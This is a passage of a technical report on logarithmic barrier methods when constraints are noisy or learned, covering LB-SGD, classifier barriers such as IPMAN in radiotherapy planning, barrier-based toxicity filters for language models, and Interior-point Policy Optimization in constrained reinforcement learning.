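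For one constraint, the true barrier gradient is ∇f − μ∇c/c. LB-SGD replaces c with a measured value v, and ∇c with a measured gradient G. The error in the barrier term then has two parts:

G/v − ∇c/c = (G − ∇c)/c + G(1/v − 1/c).

The part of the error due to the measured gradient has 1/c as a factor. The part due to the measured value is larger near the boundary, because 1/v − 1/c = (c − v)/(cv), which is roughly the value error divided by c².

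Lemma 1 of the paper turns this into a bound. Let σ be the noise level of v, s the noise level of G, b a bound on any systematic error in G, and L a bound on the length of ∇c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated barrier gradient is at most

E₀ + (μ/v)(b + sq) + μLσq/(cv), where q = √ln(1/δ)

and E₀ is the corresponding bound for the objective's gradient. Each further constraint adds two more terms of the same form. When v is close to c, the value-error term scales as μσ/c².

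The table shows the two noise terms, without the factor q, for μ = 0.01, L = 1 and σ = s = 0.001.

| Constraint value c | Error from the measured gradient, μs/c | Error from the measured value, μσ/c² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

In the running example, the minimizer is at c = 0.01, where the barrier's slope has size 1. Noise of 0.001 in the constraint value causes an error of about 0.1, or 10%, in the slope. Halfway to the boundary, the same noise causes four times the absolute error.

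If the operator can measure only values, LB-SGD estimates gradients from differences between nearby points. These points must also be safe, so their distance ν from the current point must shrink as that point approaches the boundary. The noise in a difference quotient grows as σ/ν, so with ν proportional to c, the error from the measured gradient also grows as μσ/c².

The estimate is biased even if every measurement is unbiased, because the average of 1/v is not 1/c. Suppose the true value is 0.01 and the measurement is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015. The average of 1/v is then about 133 instead of 100, so the barrier is too strong, but the error is a cautious one. Larger noise can flip the sign. If the two equally likely measurements are instead 0.03 and −0.01, the average of 1/v is about −33, and the barrier on average pulls the solver toward the boundary. Averaging many measurements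 of the constraint before dividing reduces this bias, but averaging separately computed ratios does not. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues also replaced any measured value below a small positive threshold with the threshold itself, which kept the denominator positive.

Newton's method would remove part of the amplification, as it does for rounding errors. It divides by the curvature across the boundary, about μ/c², which turns an error of μσ/c² from the constraint value into one of about σ. But noise in the measured gradient can point in any direction, including along the boundary, where the curvature is too small to shrink it. In the two-variable example, suppose the measured gradient of x₁ is (1, κ) instead of (1, 0), and the solver uses it in both the barrier gradient and the Hessian. The full Newton step then lands at x₂ = κ, whatever the value of μ. Newton's method therefore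 protects against small value errors but not against errors in the direction of the constraint gradient. LB-SGD has even less protection because it takes gradient steps without dividing by the curvature.

### A safe step size and its cost

LB-SGD relies on short steps for its safety. From the measured value it computes a cautious lower estimate, c₋ = v − σq. It also computes an upper estimate θ of how fast the constraint changes along the direction of the step. If g is the estimated barrier gradient and M limits how fast ∇c can change, the algorithm multiplies g by

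γ = min{ c₋ / [(2θ + √(c₋M)) ‖g‖], 1/M_B }.

The first quantity in the minimum ensures that the constraint keeps at least half its value after the step. For a straight boundary approached head-on with a slope of 1, the step covers at most half the distance to the boundary. The second quantity limits the step where the barrier gradient changes quickly. With one constraint, M_B = M₀ + 10μM/c₋ + 8μθ²/c₋², where M₀ bounds how fast the objective's gradient can change.

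Near the boundary, the last term usually dominates. At μ = c₋ = 0.01 and θ = 1, it is 800, so γ is at most 0.00125. Because θ depends on the direction of the step, a step parallel to the boundary can be longer than one toward it. An earlier version of the approach used one worst-case slope for all directions, which made the steps shorter than necessary.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

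- The feasible set has a limited diameter.
- The objective and constraints are smooth, with known upper limits on their slopes and on how fast the slopes change.
- The operator knows a starting point at which every constraint exceeds some positive number β.
- At every point close to the boundary, a single direction increases all the nearly active constraints at some minimum rate l. A narrow corridor between two opposing walls can break this condition.
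- The measured values are unbiased, and large measurement errors are very rare.

Under these assumptions, all the points LB-SGD visits are feasible with a probability the operator can choose. The proof divides the permitted risk among all steps and constraints. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps with two constraints, each check may fail with a probability of only 5 × 10⁻⁶. The cautious estimate still lies only about 3.5σ below the measured value, because the margin depends on q through a logarithm.

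The algorithm could stay safe and still stop making progress, because the permitted step would be zero if c₋ reached zero. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently accurate measurements, the iterates keep a distance proportional to μ from the boundary. The constant of proportionality is ½(l/(4L(2m + 1)))^m, so the guaranteed distance falls steeply with the number of constraints m. Even in the best case, l = L, the constant is 1/24 for one constraint and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for five.

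The algorithm also needs many measurements. For a non-convex problem, it needs on the order of μ⁻³ steps to bring the barrier gradient below μ, and μ⁻⁴ measurements at each step, for a total of μ⁻⁷. Making μ ten times smaller therefore raises the bound by a factor of ten million. Convex problems need about μ⁻⁶ measurements and strongly convex ones about μ⁻⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. If only function values are available, the totals also grow with the square of the number of variables.

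Most of these measurements are needed because of the steep layer at the boundary. In the running example, the curvature at the minimizer is 1/μ, so a gradient below μ requires a position accurate to about μ². The noise in the constraint value must also be about μ². Averaging n measurements reduces noise only by a factor of √n, so each step needs on the order of μ⁻⁴ measurements. Without constraints, the best possible method for smooth non-convex problems needs μ⁻⁴ measurements in total in the worst case. The paper attributes the additional factor of μ⁻³ to the safety requirement.

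In experiments, LB-SGD worked with far fewer measurements than the theory requires. On small quadratic problems with a noise level of 0.001, it used only one or two per step. On a 20-variable problem whose solution lay on the boundary, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, which fits a statistical model and searches along one line at a time, took 1,038 seconds. LineBO could also get stuck at a wrong boundary point, where few directions are both safe and an improvement. It did not get stuck when the feasible region was enlarged so that the solution lay inside.

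One experiment used LB-SGD in a setting its theory does not cover, training simulated robots to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The policy, the function that chooses the robot's actions, was a neural network with about 588,400 parameters. A learned model of the environment supplied the estimates. Its errors are systematic, so the assumption of unbiased values fails. A constant error in the constraint value shifts the boundary just as ε does above, and averaging does not remove it. According to the paper, the condition on nearly active constraints holds because there was only one constraint, but even a single constraint needs a slope that stays away from zero near the boundary.

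Each robot first trained on an easier version of the task, with a larger goal area, so that it had a safe start. When the goal shrank, LB-SGD kept all three types of robot within the safety limit. A method based on an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, broke the limit soon after the change. LB-SGD's policies performed slightly worse on the task because staying safe limited how much they explored.

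### A network fitted to the barrier itself

Suppose a designer trains a network N to reproduce the whole term −μ ln c(x), where c(x) = x. Networks with the usual continuous activation functions are bounded on any closed and bounded region, but −μ ln x grows without limit as x approaches zero. The worst-case error of N over 0 < x ≤ 1 is therefore infinite, regardless of the network's size or training time.

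Large errors in a learned barrier's slope near the boundary can add little to the training loss. Consider a network that equals the barrier −μ ln x for x ≥ a and is constant between a and the boundary at x = 0. Its mean squared error over the interval from 0 to 1 is 2μ²a. For μ = 0.1 and a = 0.001, the root-mean-square error is 0.0045, even though the network's slope is zero everywhere between x = 0 and x = 0.001.

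A limit on the network's slope matters more than a limit on its output. If the network N has Lipschitz constant L, its slope never exceeds L in size. The barrier −μ ln x has a slope of size μ/x, so the network can match that slope only where x ≥ μ/L. For μ = 0.01 and L = 10, the network is too flat everywhere within 0.001 of the boundary.

Whether this flatness shifts the minimizer depends on the objective's slope. If the slope is λ, the exact barrier balances it at x = μ/λ. A network with L ≥ λ can be steep enough at that point and may give the correct minimizer. If L < λ, no point balances the objective, and the solver keeps moving until it crosses the boundary.

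This causes a problem for the usual practice of lowering μ. A designer might train one network N₁ to approximate −ln c and multiply it by each new value of μ. If the slope of N₁ is at most L₁, the slope of μN₁ is at most μL₁. With L₁ = 100 and an objective slope of 1, the learned barrier can no longer stop the solver from crossing the boundary once μ is below 0.01, whereas an exact logarithm can at any positive μ.

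A learned barrier also lacks the logarithm's protection against long steps. The exact term is undefined outside the feasible region, so a solver can reject any trial point there. A network returns a finite number at every point, and its training data contain no correct values for infeasible points. For the flattened network above, with μ = 0.1, a = 0.001 and the objective x, the objective plus the network's output is about 0.33 at the true barrier minimizer, x = 0.1, and about −0.31 at x = −1. A solver that accepts any sufficient decrease could therefore step across the boundary.

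The harmless ill-conditioning carries over only if the network reproduces the barrier's curvature. In the two-variable example, suppose that near the minimizer the slopes of N are wrong by constants s₁ across the boundary and s₂ along it. The solver then returns x₁ = μ/(1 + s₁) and x₂ = −s₂. The error across the boundary shrinks with μ, as it does in an exact solver, but the error along the boundary remains. To reproduce the barrier's curvature at μ = 10⁻⁶, however, the network's slope would have to double over a distance of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the network is smoother than that, it lacks the large curvature that shrinks errors across the boundary.

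Fitting c and then taking an exact logarithm, as Babier and colleagues do with their classifier, avoids these problems but misplaces the boundary.

### Noisy objectives with exact constraints

Several interior-point methods tolerate noise in the objective but assume exact constraints. *On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods for Bound-Constrained Nonlinear Optimization Problems* (Dezfulian and Wächter, 2024) studies problems whose only constraints are x ≥ 0. The objective and its derivatives have bounded errors that the user cannot reduce. Dezfulian and Wächter call it crucial that the barrier terms and their derivatives are exact, which is easy to arrange when each constraint is just a variable.

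The modified method differs from a standard barrier method only in its rule for accepting steps. The standard rule accepts a step if it lowers the barrier objective by enough. Each of the two values it compares may be wrong by up to ε_f, so the modified rule allows a slack of slightly more than 2ε_f. The method then keeps returning to points where the norm of the barrier gradient is below a threshold that depends on the noise.

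If the gradient is measured by its ordinary length, this result becomes meaningless as μ goes to zero, because the threshold goes to infinity while the gradient remains bounded. Dezfulian and Wächter therefore scale each component of the gradient by the corresponding variable's distance from its bound. This cancels the barrier's large curvature, much as dividing by the Hessian does in a Newton step.

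Near a solution that satisfies strict complementarity and a curvature condition, they also measure each variable's error relative to its distance from the bound. If the noise is small enough, this relative error eventually stays below a limit that does not depend on μ. In their example, the objective is ½(x₁ − 1)² + x₂, the gradient noise is at most 0.02, the Hessian noise at most 0.01, and μ = 10⁻⁶. Once the iterates are close enough, the relative error settles at no more than about 5%. That is an absolute error of at most about 0.05 for x₁, whose solution is near 1, and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for x₂, whose barrier minimizer is 10⁻⁶.

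The difference arises because noise that changes the objective's slope in x₂ from 1 to 1 + e moves the minimizer from μ to μ/(1 + e), a relative change of about e. The method can therefore still identify which constraints are active. In a four-variable test with gradient noise of 0.1, the three variables with active constraints approached zero steadily as μ fell, while the other kept fluctuating around its correct value of 1.

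Dezfulian and Wächter conclude that it can help to keep lowering μ even below the noise level, but with a learned constraint it does not help. In the running example, an error of 0.01 in the slope of the objective moves the minimizer by about 1% of μ, whereas an error of 0.01 in the constraint moves it by 0.01, far more than μ at the end of a run.

In *A Stochastic-Gradient-based Interior-Point Algorithm for Solving Smooth Bound-Constrained Optimization Problems*, Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2024) also assume that the constraints are known upper and lower bounds on the variables. Their objective gradients are random estimates whose error stays below a known limit. The algorithm keeps every iterate at least a distance θ inside the bounds and lowers θ and μ on a schedule fixed in advance. This avoids having to determine from noisy gradients when a barrier problem is solved well enough.

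The inner region limits how fast the barrier gradient can change. The gradient's Lipschitz constant there is at most that of the objective's gradient plus 2μ/θ². For μ = θ = 0.001, the added term is 2,000. If θ alone falls to 0.0001, the term rises to 200,000, so the steps have to shrink. The schedules for μ, θ and the step size therefore have to be chosen together, under stricter conditions for random gradients than for exact ones. If a learned ĉ with an error of up to ε defined the inner region, a point with ĉ ≥ θ would be guaranteed feasible only while θ ≥ ε, but the method's convergence proof requires θ to go to zero.

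*A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method* (Fang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows nonlinear constraints, but these are still deterministic and only the objective is noisy. Estimates of the objective's value can be biased, and estimates of its gradient can have unbounded variance, provided that both are accurate enough with a fixed probability. The method lowers μ only when an estimate suggests that the current barrier problem is nearly solved, so unlike the method of Curtis and colleagues, it needs no condition on how fast μ falls.

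The method applies the logarithm to an additional variable s, called a slack variable, and requires c(x) = s at the solution. The solver stores s exactly and keeps it positive by never letting a step reduce it by more than a set fraction, such as 90% or 99%. The equation c(x) = s need not hold until the solver reaches the solution, so the solver can start from an infeasible point, but its intermediate points may also violate the constraint. This makes the method unsuitable for the machine operator in Usmanova and colleagues' setting, who has to try every point on real equipment.

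Slack variables would also change the effect of noise in the constraint, although Fang and colleagues do not analyze that case. The barrier's slope would be μ/s, and because s is known exactly, noisy constraint values would no longer cause an error of order μσ/c² in the slope. A systematic error would remain. With the learned constraint x + ε = s in the running example, the solver finds s = μ and returns x = μ − ε, the same point as before, which is infeasible when μ is below ε.

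## Classifiers used as barriers for an unknown feasible set

Babier and colleagues use a classifier as a barrier in a method called Interior Point Methods with Adversarial Networks (IPMAN). The classifier outputs a number near 1 for feasible decisions and near 0 for infeasible ones. It learns only from yes-or-no labels, so nobody has to measure by how much a decision passes or fails. IPMAN handles many related problems at once. In radiotherapy, each patient has a different feasible set, so the classifier receives the patient's CT scan together with the proposed dose.

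### The δ-barrier and its two-sided bound

Because a trained classifier is imperfect, IPMAN's theory allows the barrier to be wrong within a distance δ of the feasible set. A δ-barrier is a function φ(x), with values of at least 0 and less than 1, that is

- positive at every feasible point, and
- zero at every point that lies δ or more from the feasible set.

At infeasible points less than δ from the true boundary, φ can be positive or zero. The solver minimizes f(x) − μ ln φ(x), which is infinite wherever φ is zero, so it can overshoot the boundary, but only by less than δ.

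Let z be the best feasible point, x_μ the minimizer of the barrier objective, and L the Lipschitz constant of f. Theorem 1 of the paper is

f(x_μ) − Cμ < f(z) < f(x_μ) + δL, where C = −ln φ(z).

The point x_μ is worse than the best feasible point by less than Cμ. Because x_μ may be infeasible, it may instead be better, but by less than δL.

The left inequality follows from the fact that x_μ minimizes the barrier objective, whose value there is therefore no higher than at z:

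f(x_μ) − μ ln φ(x_μ) ≤ f(z) − μ ln φ(z) = f(z) + Cμ.

Because φ is less than 1, the term −μ ln φ(x_μ) is positive. Dropping it leaves f(x_μ) < f(z) + Cμ.

The right-hand inequality has two cases. If x_μ is feasible, f(z) ≤ f(x_μ), since no feasible point has a lower value of f than z. If x_μ is infeasible, some feasible point y lies less than δ away, so f(z) ≤ f(y) < f(x_μ) + δL.

C and δ depend on φ and the problem but not on μ, so lowering μ toward zero shrinks Cμ toward zero and leaves δL unchanged. One example is minimizing x over the interval from 0 to 1, with φ(x) = (x + 0.01)/2 between −0.01 and 1, and zero to the left of −0.01 and just beyond 1. This φ gives a δ-barrier with δ = 0.01 and C = ln 200, or about 5.3. Its minimizer is x_μ = μ − 0.01, the same as for the learned constraint with an error of 0.01 inside an exact logarithm. At μ = 0.1, the theorem bounds x_μ between −0.01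 and 0.53, and the actual value is 0.09. At μ = 0.001, the range narrows to between −0.01 and 0.0053, but the actual value is −0.009, which is infeasible.

Babier and colleagues note that δ = 0 gives the classical bound for interior-point methods. Their proof doesn't cover that case if z lies on the boundary, because an exact barrier has φ(z) = 0 there, so C is infinite. C grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, so this matters little in practice. In the example, δ = 10⁻⁶ gives C = 14.5.

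The paper's appendix gives conditions under which solutions must change from feasible to infeasible as μ decreases. Some feasible point must have a larger φ than every infeasible point, and some infeasible point must have a better objective value than z and a smaller φ than every feasible point. Every solution is then feasible when μ is large enough and infeasible when μ is small enough. Anyone who can check feasibility can therefore lower μ in steps, check each solution, and keep the last feasible one. In the example, halving μ from 0.1 gives solutions of 0.09, 0.04, 0.015, 0.0025 and −0.00375, so this procedure returns 0.0025. However, it requires a valid δ-barrier from the start and several feasibility checks for every new problem.

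### The training loop

IPMAN avoids those checks at the time of use by training a second network, the generator, to propose a decision directly from the patient's scan. The designer needs a set of known feasible decisions and a feasibility oracle, which is any procedure that labels a decision correctly, such as a human expert or a look-up table. The designer must also know a region P, bounded by linear constraints, that contains every feasible set. Each round of training has four steps:

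1. Train the classifier to output 1 on the feasible decisions collected so far and 0 on the infeasible ones.
2. Train the generator to minimize the average of f − μ ln φ over the training patients, with the classifier as φ. Repeat this for several values of μ.
3. Have the oracle label the generator's decisions.
4. Add the labeled decisions to the two data sets and start the next round.

The third step labels decisions in the regions the optimizer reaches. If the generator finds a region that the classifier wrongly accepts, the oracle rejects those decisions, and the next classifier trains on the corrected labels. Large values of μ produce decisions well inside the feasible set and small values produce decisions near or beyond its edge, so using several values gives the classifier examples from both sides.

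The paper proves that each round shrinks the set of classifiers that fit all the data perfectly. The proof gives no rate, so the designer cannot use it to work out how many rounds will bring δ below a required value. A perfect fit to the data is also not enough to make the classifier a δ-barrier. Babier and colleagues require zero loss on a distribution of feasible examples that covers the whole feasible set and a distribution of infeasible examples that covers everything outside P.

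A classifier can also be too cautious and output zero at the true optimum z, in which case it is not a δ-barrier. The paper still derives a bound by constructing an artificial δ-barrier with the same minimizer, but notes that this bound need not shrink with μ. The term that replaces Cμ is at least f(x_μ) minus the minimum of f over P, so the lower bound on f(z) is no stronger than the obvious one, that f(z) is at least this minimum.

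### Feasibility in radiotherapy plans

Babier and colleagues tested IPMAN on 217 treatment plans for head-and-neck cancer, with 100 for training, 67 for validation and 50 for testing. Each plan assigns a dose to every cell of a 128 × 128 × 128 grid. The objective was the average dose to healthy organs. The hidden constraints were upper limits on the dose to four organs and lower limits of up to 70 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) on the dose to three tumor volumes. The oracle was a look-up table built from the real plans. Because few plans can meet all seven criteria, it required a generated plan to meet only the ones that the patient's real plan had met.

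The two comparison models, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a generative adversarial network (GAN), predicted doses from the scans without a barrier. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that distinguishes the generator's outputs from real plans. IPMAN ran for 11 rounds, which took about 24 hours, and the comparison models trained for about as long. A plan counted as feasible if it met each required criterion to within 1 Gy.

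In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the tumor criteria with those of another clinic, which required 72 Gy instead of 70 for the main tumor volume. None of the real plans reached that dose, so the generator could not learn to reach it by imitating them.

| Model | Original criteria: feasible plans | Organ dose (Gy) | New criteria: feasible plans | Organ dose (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
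| CNN | 78% | 41.0 | not tested | not tested |
| GAN | 86% | 40.3 | 18.3% | 40.3 |
| IPMAN, μ = 256 | 82% | 41.0 | 64% | 42.3 |
| IPMAN, μ = 64 | 88% | 41.0 | 66% | 42.3 |
| IPMAN, μ = 16 | 88% | 40.0 | 26% | 34.3 |
| IPMAN, μ = 4 | 94% | 37.8 | 0% | 10.0 |

Under the original criteria, the smallest μ gave both the lowest organ dose and the most feasible plans, although the theory suggests that a small μ risks infeasibility. Its plans were feasible for 94% of the 50 patients, compared with 86% for the GAN. This is partly because four of the seven hidden constraints limit the dose to organs, which the objective already pushes down. The share of plans that met the left salivary gland's limit rose from 70% at μ = 256 to 100% at μ = 4. The share that met the 70 Gy tumor criterion, which opposes the objective, fell from 97.6% to 92.8%, as the theory would predict. The training loss also contained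 a term that pulled each dose toward the patient's real plan, which was feasible by definition.

The second experiment dropped that term because the real plans were no longer reliable examples. At μ = 4, every generated plan met the organ limits, but none met any tumor criterion. The generator had lowered the objective by giving too little radiation to everything, including the tumors. Babier and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on too few plans that were feasible under the new criteria to be a δ-barrier. At μ = 256 and 64, about two-thirds of the plans were feasible, and 95.2% met the new 72 Gy criterion, compared with 7.3% for the GAN. The method can therefore learn a constraint that its original data never satisfied, but only with a strong enough barrier.

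The form of the loss may also have contributed to the collapse. The paper writes the radiotherapy loss once with the logarithm of the classifier outputs and twice with the outputs themselves. Without the logarithm, each of the seven outputs can change the loss by at most μ, so violating every constraint adds at most 28 to the loss at μ = 4. If the loss measured dose in Gy, lowering the organ dose from 42.3 to 10.0 Gy reduced it by 32.3, which is more than that penalty. At μ = 16, the maximum penalty is 112, and the collapse was only partial.

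A later version of the paper, *Learning to Optimize Contextually Constrained Problems for Real-Time Decision Generation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2025), adds a test on investment portfolios. In this test, IPMAN was less sensitive to errors in estimated parameters than a conventional method that first predicts the parameters and then optimizes.

### The bound for new patients

The generator trains on a sample of patients, so its performance on new ones needs a separate argument. Babier and colleagues assume that all patients are independent draws from the same distribution, that the generator F minimizes its training loss exactly, and that a final step moves any decision outside P to the nearest point of P. They also need φ to be a δ-barrier for the new patient. For any tolerance γ > 0, the inequality

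f(F) − Cμ − γ < f(z) < f(F) + δL + γ

then holds for a random new patient with probability at least

1 − [E + K√(ln(1/β)/(2N)) + √(2n) L′R] / γ.

This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of the N training patients. E is the generator's average error in objective value on the training patients, compared with the exact barrier minimizers. K is a constant at least as large as the range of f over P, n is the number of decision variables, and L′ is a Lipschitz constant of f. R is the Rademacher complexity of the generator's class of networks, which measures how well those networks can fit random noise.

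The bound is very loose for a problem like the radiotherapy one. With N = 100 and β = 0.05, the second term in the brackets is 0.12K. For a tolerance of γ = 0.1K, the guaranteed probability is negative even if the other two terms are zero. Reducing that term's contribution to the failure probability to 0.1 would take about 15,000 patients. The dose grid has about 2.1 million cells, so the factor √(2n) in the last term is 2,048.

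The inequality concerns only the objective value, so a generated plan can satisfy it and still violate the constraints. The paper acknowledges that the generator may produce an infeasible decision for a new patient, or even one where φ is zero.

### A sigmoid never reaches zero

The theory requires φ to be exactly zero far enough from the feasible set, but the radiotherapy classifier ends in a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is positive for every t. So, strictly by the definition, the classifier is not a δ-barrier for any finite δ. If the solver must stay inside P, the δ in the theorem is the largest distance from a point of P to the feasible set, however accurate the classifier is.

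The following example, derived for this report, shows the effect on the minimizer. Let the constraint again be x ≥ 0, and let the classifier be σ(kx) with k = 100. With a threshold of ½, it labels every point correctly. The solver minimizes

x − μ ln σ(kx).

The slope of this function is 1 − μk/(1 + eᵏˣ). Setting it to zero gives eᵏˣ = μk − 1, so the minimizer is

x = ln(μk − 1)/k,

provided that μk is greater than 1.

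| μ | Minimizer with the exact barrier −μ ln x | Minimizer with −μ ln σ(100x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.007 |
| 0.01 or less | μ | none |

Like any network with a limited slope, the sigmoid barrier can exert only a limited force against the objective, here at most μk, and μk/2 at the boundary. The objective has a slope of 1 toward the boundary, so the minimizer is feasible only if μk ≥ 2. If μk ≤ 1, the barrier cannot stop the solver, and inside a bounded region P the solver goes to the edge. For an objective with slope λ, the thresholds become μ = 2λ/k and μ = λ/k. The classifier in this example makes no classification errors, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

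Far outside the feasible set, −μ ln σ(kx) is almost exactly μk|x|, a linear penalty with weight μk, which weakens as μ falls.

The designer can compensate by multiplying the sigmoid's input, called the logit, by a factor k that grows as μ falls. With k = 2/μ, the minimizer in the example is x = 0 for every μ. The curvature there is 1/μ, the same as for an exact barrier at its minimizer, so the ill-conditioning returns. The solver can instead take the logarithm of the logit itself, which is zero at the classifier's boundary. The minimizer of x − μ ln(kx) is x = μ. Neither change corrects errors in where the classifier places the boundary.

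Leaving out the logarithm makes the barrier weaker still. When μ = 0.1 and the solver has reached x = −0.1, the term −μ ln σ(kx) pushes it back with a force of about 10, but −μσ(kx) exerts a force of only 0.0005 because the sigmoid is almost flat there. The objective's slope of 1 exceeds that force, so the solver moves farther out.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) makes a similar case for robots that plan their movements in a network's internal representation. The paper replaces a collision classifier in the planner's loss with a learned function that is positive at safe points, negative at unsafe ones and unbounded in both directions. The function's gradient does not vanish away from the boundary, so it still gives the planner a useful direction there. The method first computes a step toward the goal and then corrects that step for safety,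 so the goal and the safety constraint no longer compete within one loss. It also limits the share of the safety margin that a single step may use up.

### Text classifiers as control barriers

Researchers have also used classifiers as barriers for the output of language models, an approach Miyaoka and Inoue introduced in 2024 with CBF-LLM. The candidate control barrier function h is a toxicity classifier's score minus a threshold, with the sign chosen so that h is positive for acceptable texts. A filter then adjusts generation so that h does not fall too fast near zero. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) describes the approach as a constraint on the probabilities of the next token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds at each step. The paper criticizes this and related methods for either reacting late or using a restricted description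 of the model's state, and for giving no early warning that a text is heading toward an unsafe region.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) works on the model's hidden state, the vector of internal values it computes while processing a text. A learned classifier marks a safe region of hidden states, and the filter makes local corrections to keep the state inside it. If the classifier places a toxic text's hidden state in that region, the filter leaves the text unchanged.

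The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a more general result for methods that steer a model through one token added at the start of the text. Under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. By definition, some value of the added token can then always keep the classifier's score from falling too fast, but the score may still be wrong about which texts are toxic.

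Because a safety filter changes a text as little as possible, corrected texts can end up close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a small error in the score can change the label. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that existing barrier filters allow a text to come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, which leaves little room for modeling errors. Their filter enforces a fixed clearance from the threshold. They prove that if generation starts with enough clearance, it keeps that clearance throughout, and they calculate the largest disturbance under which the guarantee still holds. The proof requires that the filter's input can steer the state sufficiently and that the classifier is not degenerate.

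The protection a clearance provides depends on how the classifier's score relates to distance from the boundary. With the classifier σ(kx), requiring a score of at least 0.99 keeps x above 0.046 when k = 100, but only above 0.0046 when k = 1,000. If a classifier is trained to be more confident, the same clearance in score can therefore correspond to a tenth of the distance. To absorb an error of a given size in the boundary's position, a designer needs to know the classifier's slope there as well as its score.

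## Constraints folded into the training objective in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A designer can add a barrier term to the training objective, but it usually applies to an average over everything the policy does, not to a single decision, state or text. The training program estimates that average from a limited number of runs.

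### A limit on expected cost

After each action, the environment returns a reward and a cost. The cost might be 1 for each time step that a robot spends in a forbidden zone and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy weights θ that maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost J(θ) within a limit d:

c(θ) = d − J(θ) ≥ 0, where J(θ) = E[cost₀ + γ cost₁ + γ² cost₂ + …].

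The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later costs count less. The constraint value c is the unused part of the cost budget.

A policy can satisfy this constraint and still be unsafe in particular states or runs. Without discounting, a limit of 25 permits a policy whose total cost is 0 in 90% of runs and 250 in the other 10%. Discounting can also give late costs too little weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the total, so a policy that collides at that step in every run still meets a limit of 0.01.

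A small enough limit d does restrict how many individual runs are unsafe. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the share of runs with any unsafe step is at most d. That is 1% for d = 0.01, but for d = 25, a common benchmark setting, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A limit of zero does not work with a logarithmic barrier. Costs are never negative, so c would be zero or less for every policy, and its logarithm would never be finite.

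### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought the logarithmic barrier to this problem. Their method, Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the total costs to estimate J, and estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average action in the same state.
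3. Form the objective L(θ) + μ Σ ln(dᵢ − Jᵢ(θ)), with one logarithm for each cost limit.
4. Change θ by gradient steps that increase this objective, then return to step 1.

The reward term L comes from a standard method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each recorded action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. L is the average of

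min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20% likelier brings no further gain, which discourages large changes based on old data. The clipping does not apply to the barrier term, so it does not limit how hard the barrier can push.

The gradient in step 4 requires J as a function of θ, but the average from step 2 is only a number. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the usual solution, which is to approximate the cost of a nearby policy by

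J(θ) ≈ J(θₖ) + (average of r × cost advantage)/(1 − γ),

where θₖ is the current policy and the cost advantage is the extra cost an action leads to. The value of J then comes from the recorded costs, and its gradient comes from the estimated cost advantages. Both contain errors.

The gradient of the barrier term is −(μ/c)∇J. The weight μ/c acts as a Lagrange multiplier, which IPO sets from the remaining budget. With m constraints, Liu and colleagues prove that the result is within mμ of the best value if the optimal policy is strictly feasible. At the optimum, each multiplier times its constraint value equals μ, so the m products add up to mμ. They also assume that a point with zero gradient is a global optimum of the Lagrangian, which is correct for convex problems but can fail for a neural network. The bound applies to the clipped objective L, which only approximates the true reward.

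In Liu and colleagues' experiments, lowering μ raised both reward and cost, so they could find a suitable value by binary search. One of their tasks, Point-Gather, rewards an agent for collecting apples and limits the number of bombs it may collect. With a limit of one bomb per run, IPO's policies collected about 0.25. Policies trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at each update, collected about 1. Both methods earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. The logarithm keeps pushing costs down inside the feasible region, whereas CPO's constraint has no effect until the policy reaches the limit.

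### Infeasible starts and errors in the cost estimate

The logarithm is defined only where c is positive, so IPO must start from a policy that already meets the limit. Untrained policies often violate it. In Point-Gather, a random policy collected about 0.8 bombs per run, but the limit in the main experiment was 0.1, so the barrier term would be μ ln(−0.7), which is undefined. The published pseudocode has no step for this case. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticizes IPO for needing either a feasible start or a separate recovery phase, and because the logarithm can cause numerical problems as it goes to infinity.

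When c is negative, a program that evaluates only the gradient formula would keep running with no visible error, but the barrier would push toward higher costs. Noisy measurements can cause the same sign reversal in LB-SGD. An implementation therefore needs a rule for negative values of c, such as replacing the weight with a fixed positive cap, which makes the barrier an ordinary linear penalty beyond the limit.

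A policy can also cross the limit later in training, because IPO's step size does not depend on the distance to the boundary. If one update can raise the expected cost by 3, a policy with an expected cost of 24 can jump to 27, past a limit of 25.

The estimated cost can exceed the limit even when the true cost is below it. Suppose each update averages the costs of 20 runs, and the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the average is then about 4.5. If the limit is 25 and the true expected cost is 24, the estimate exceeds the limit about 41% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. At a true expected cost of 15, it does so about 1% of the time.

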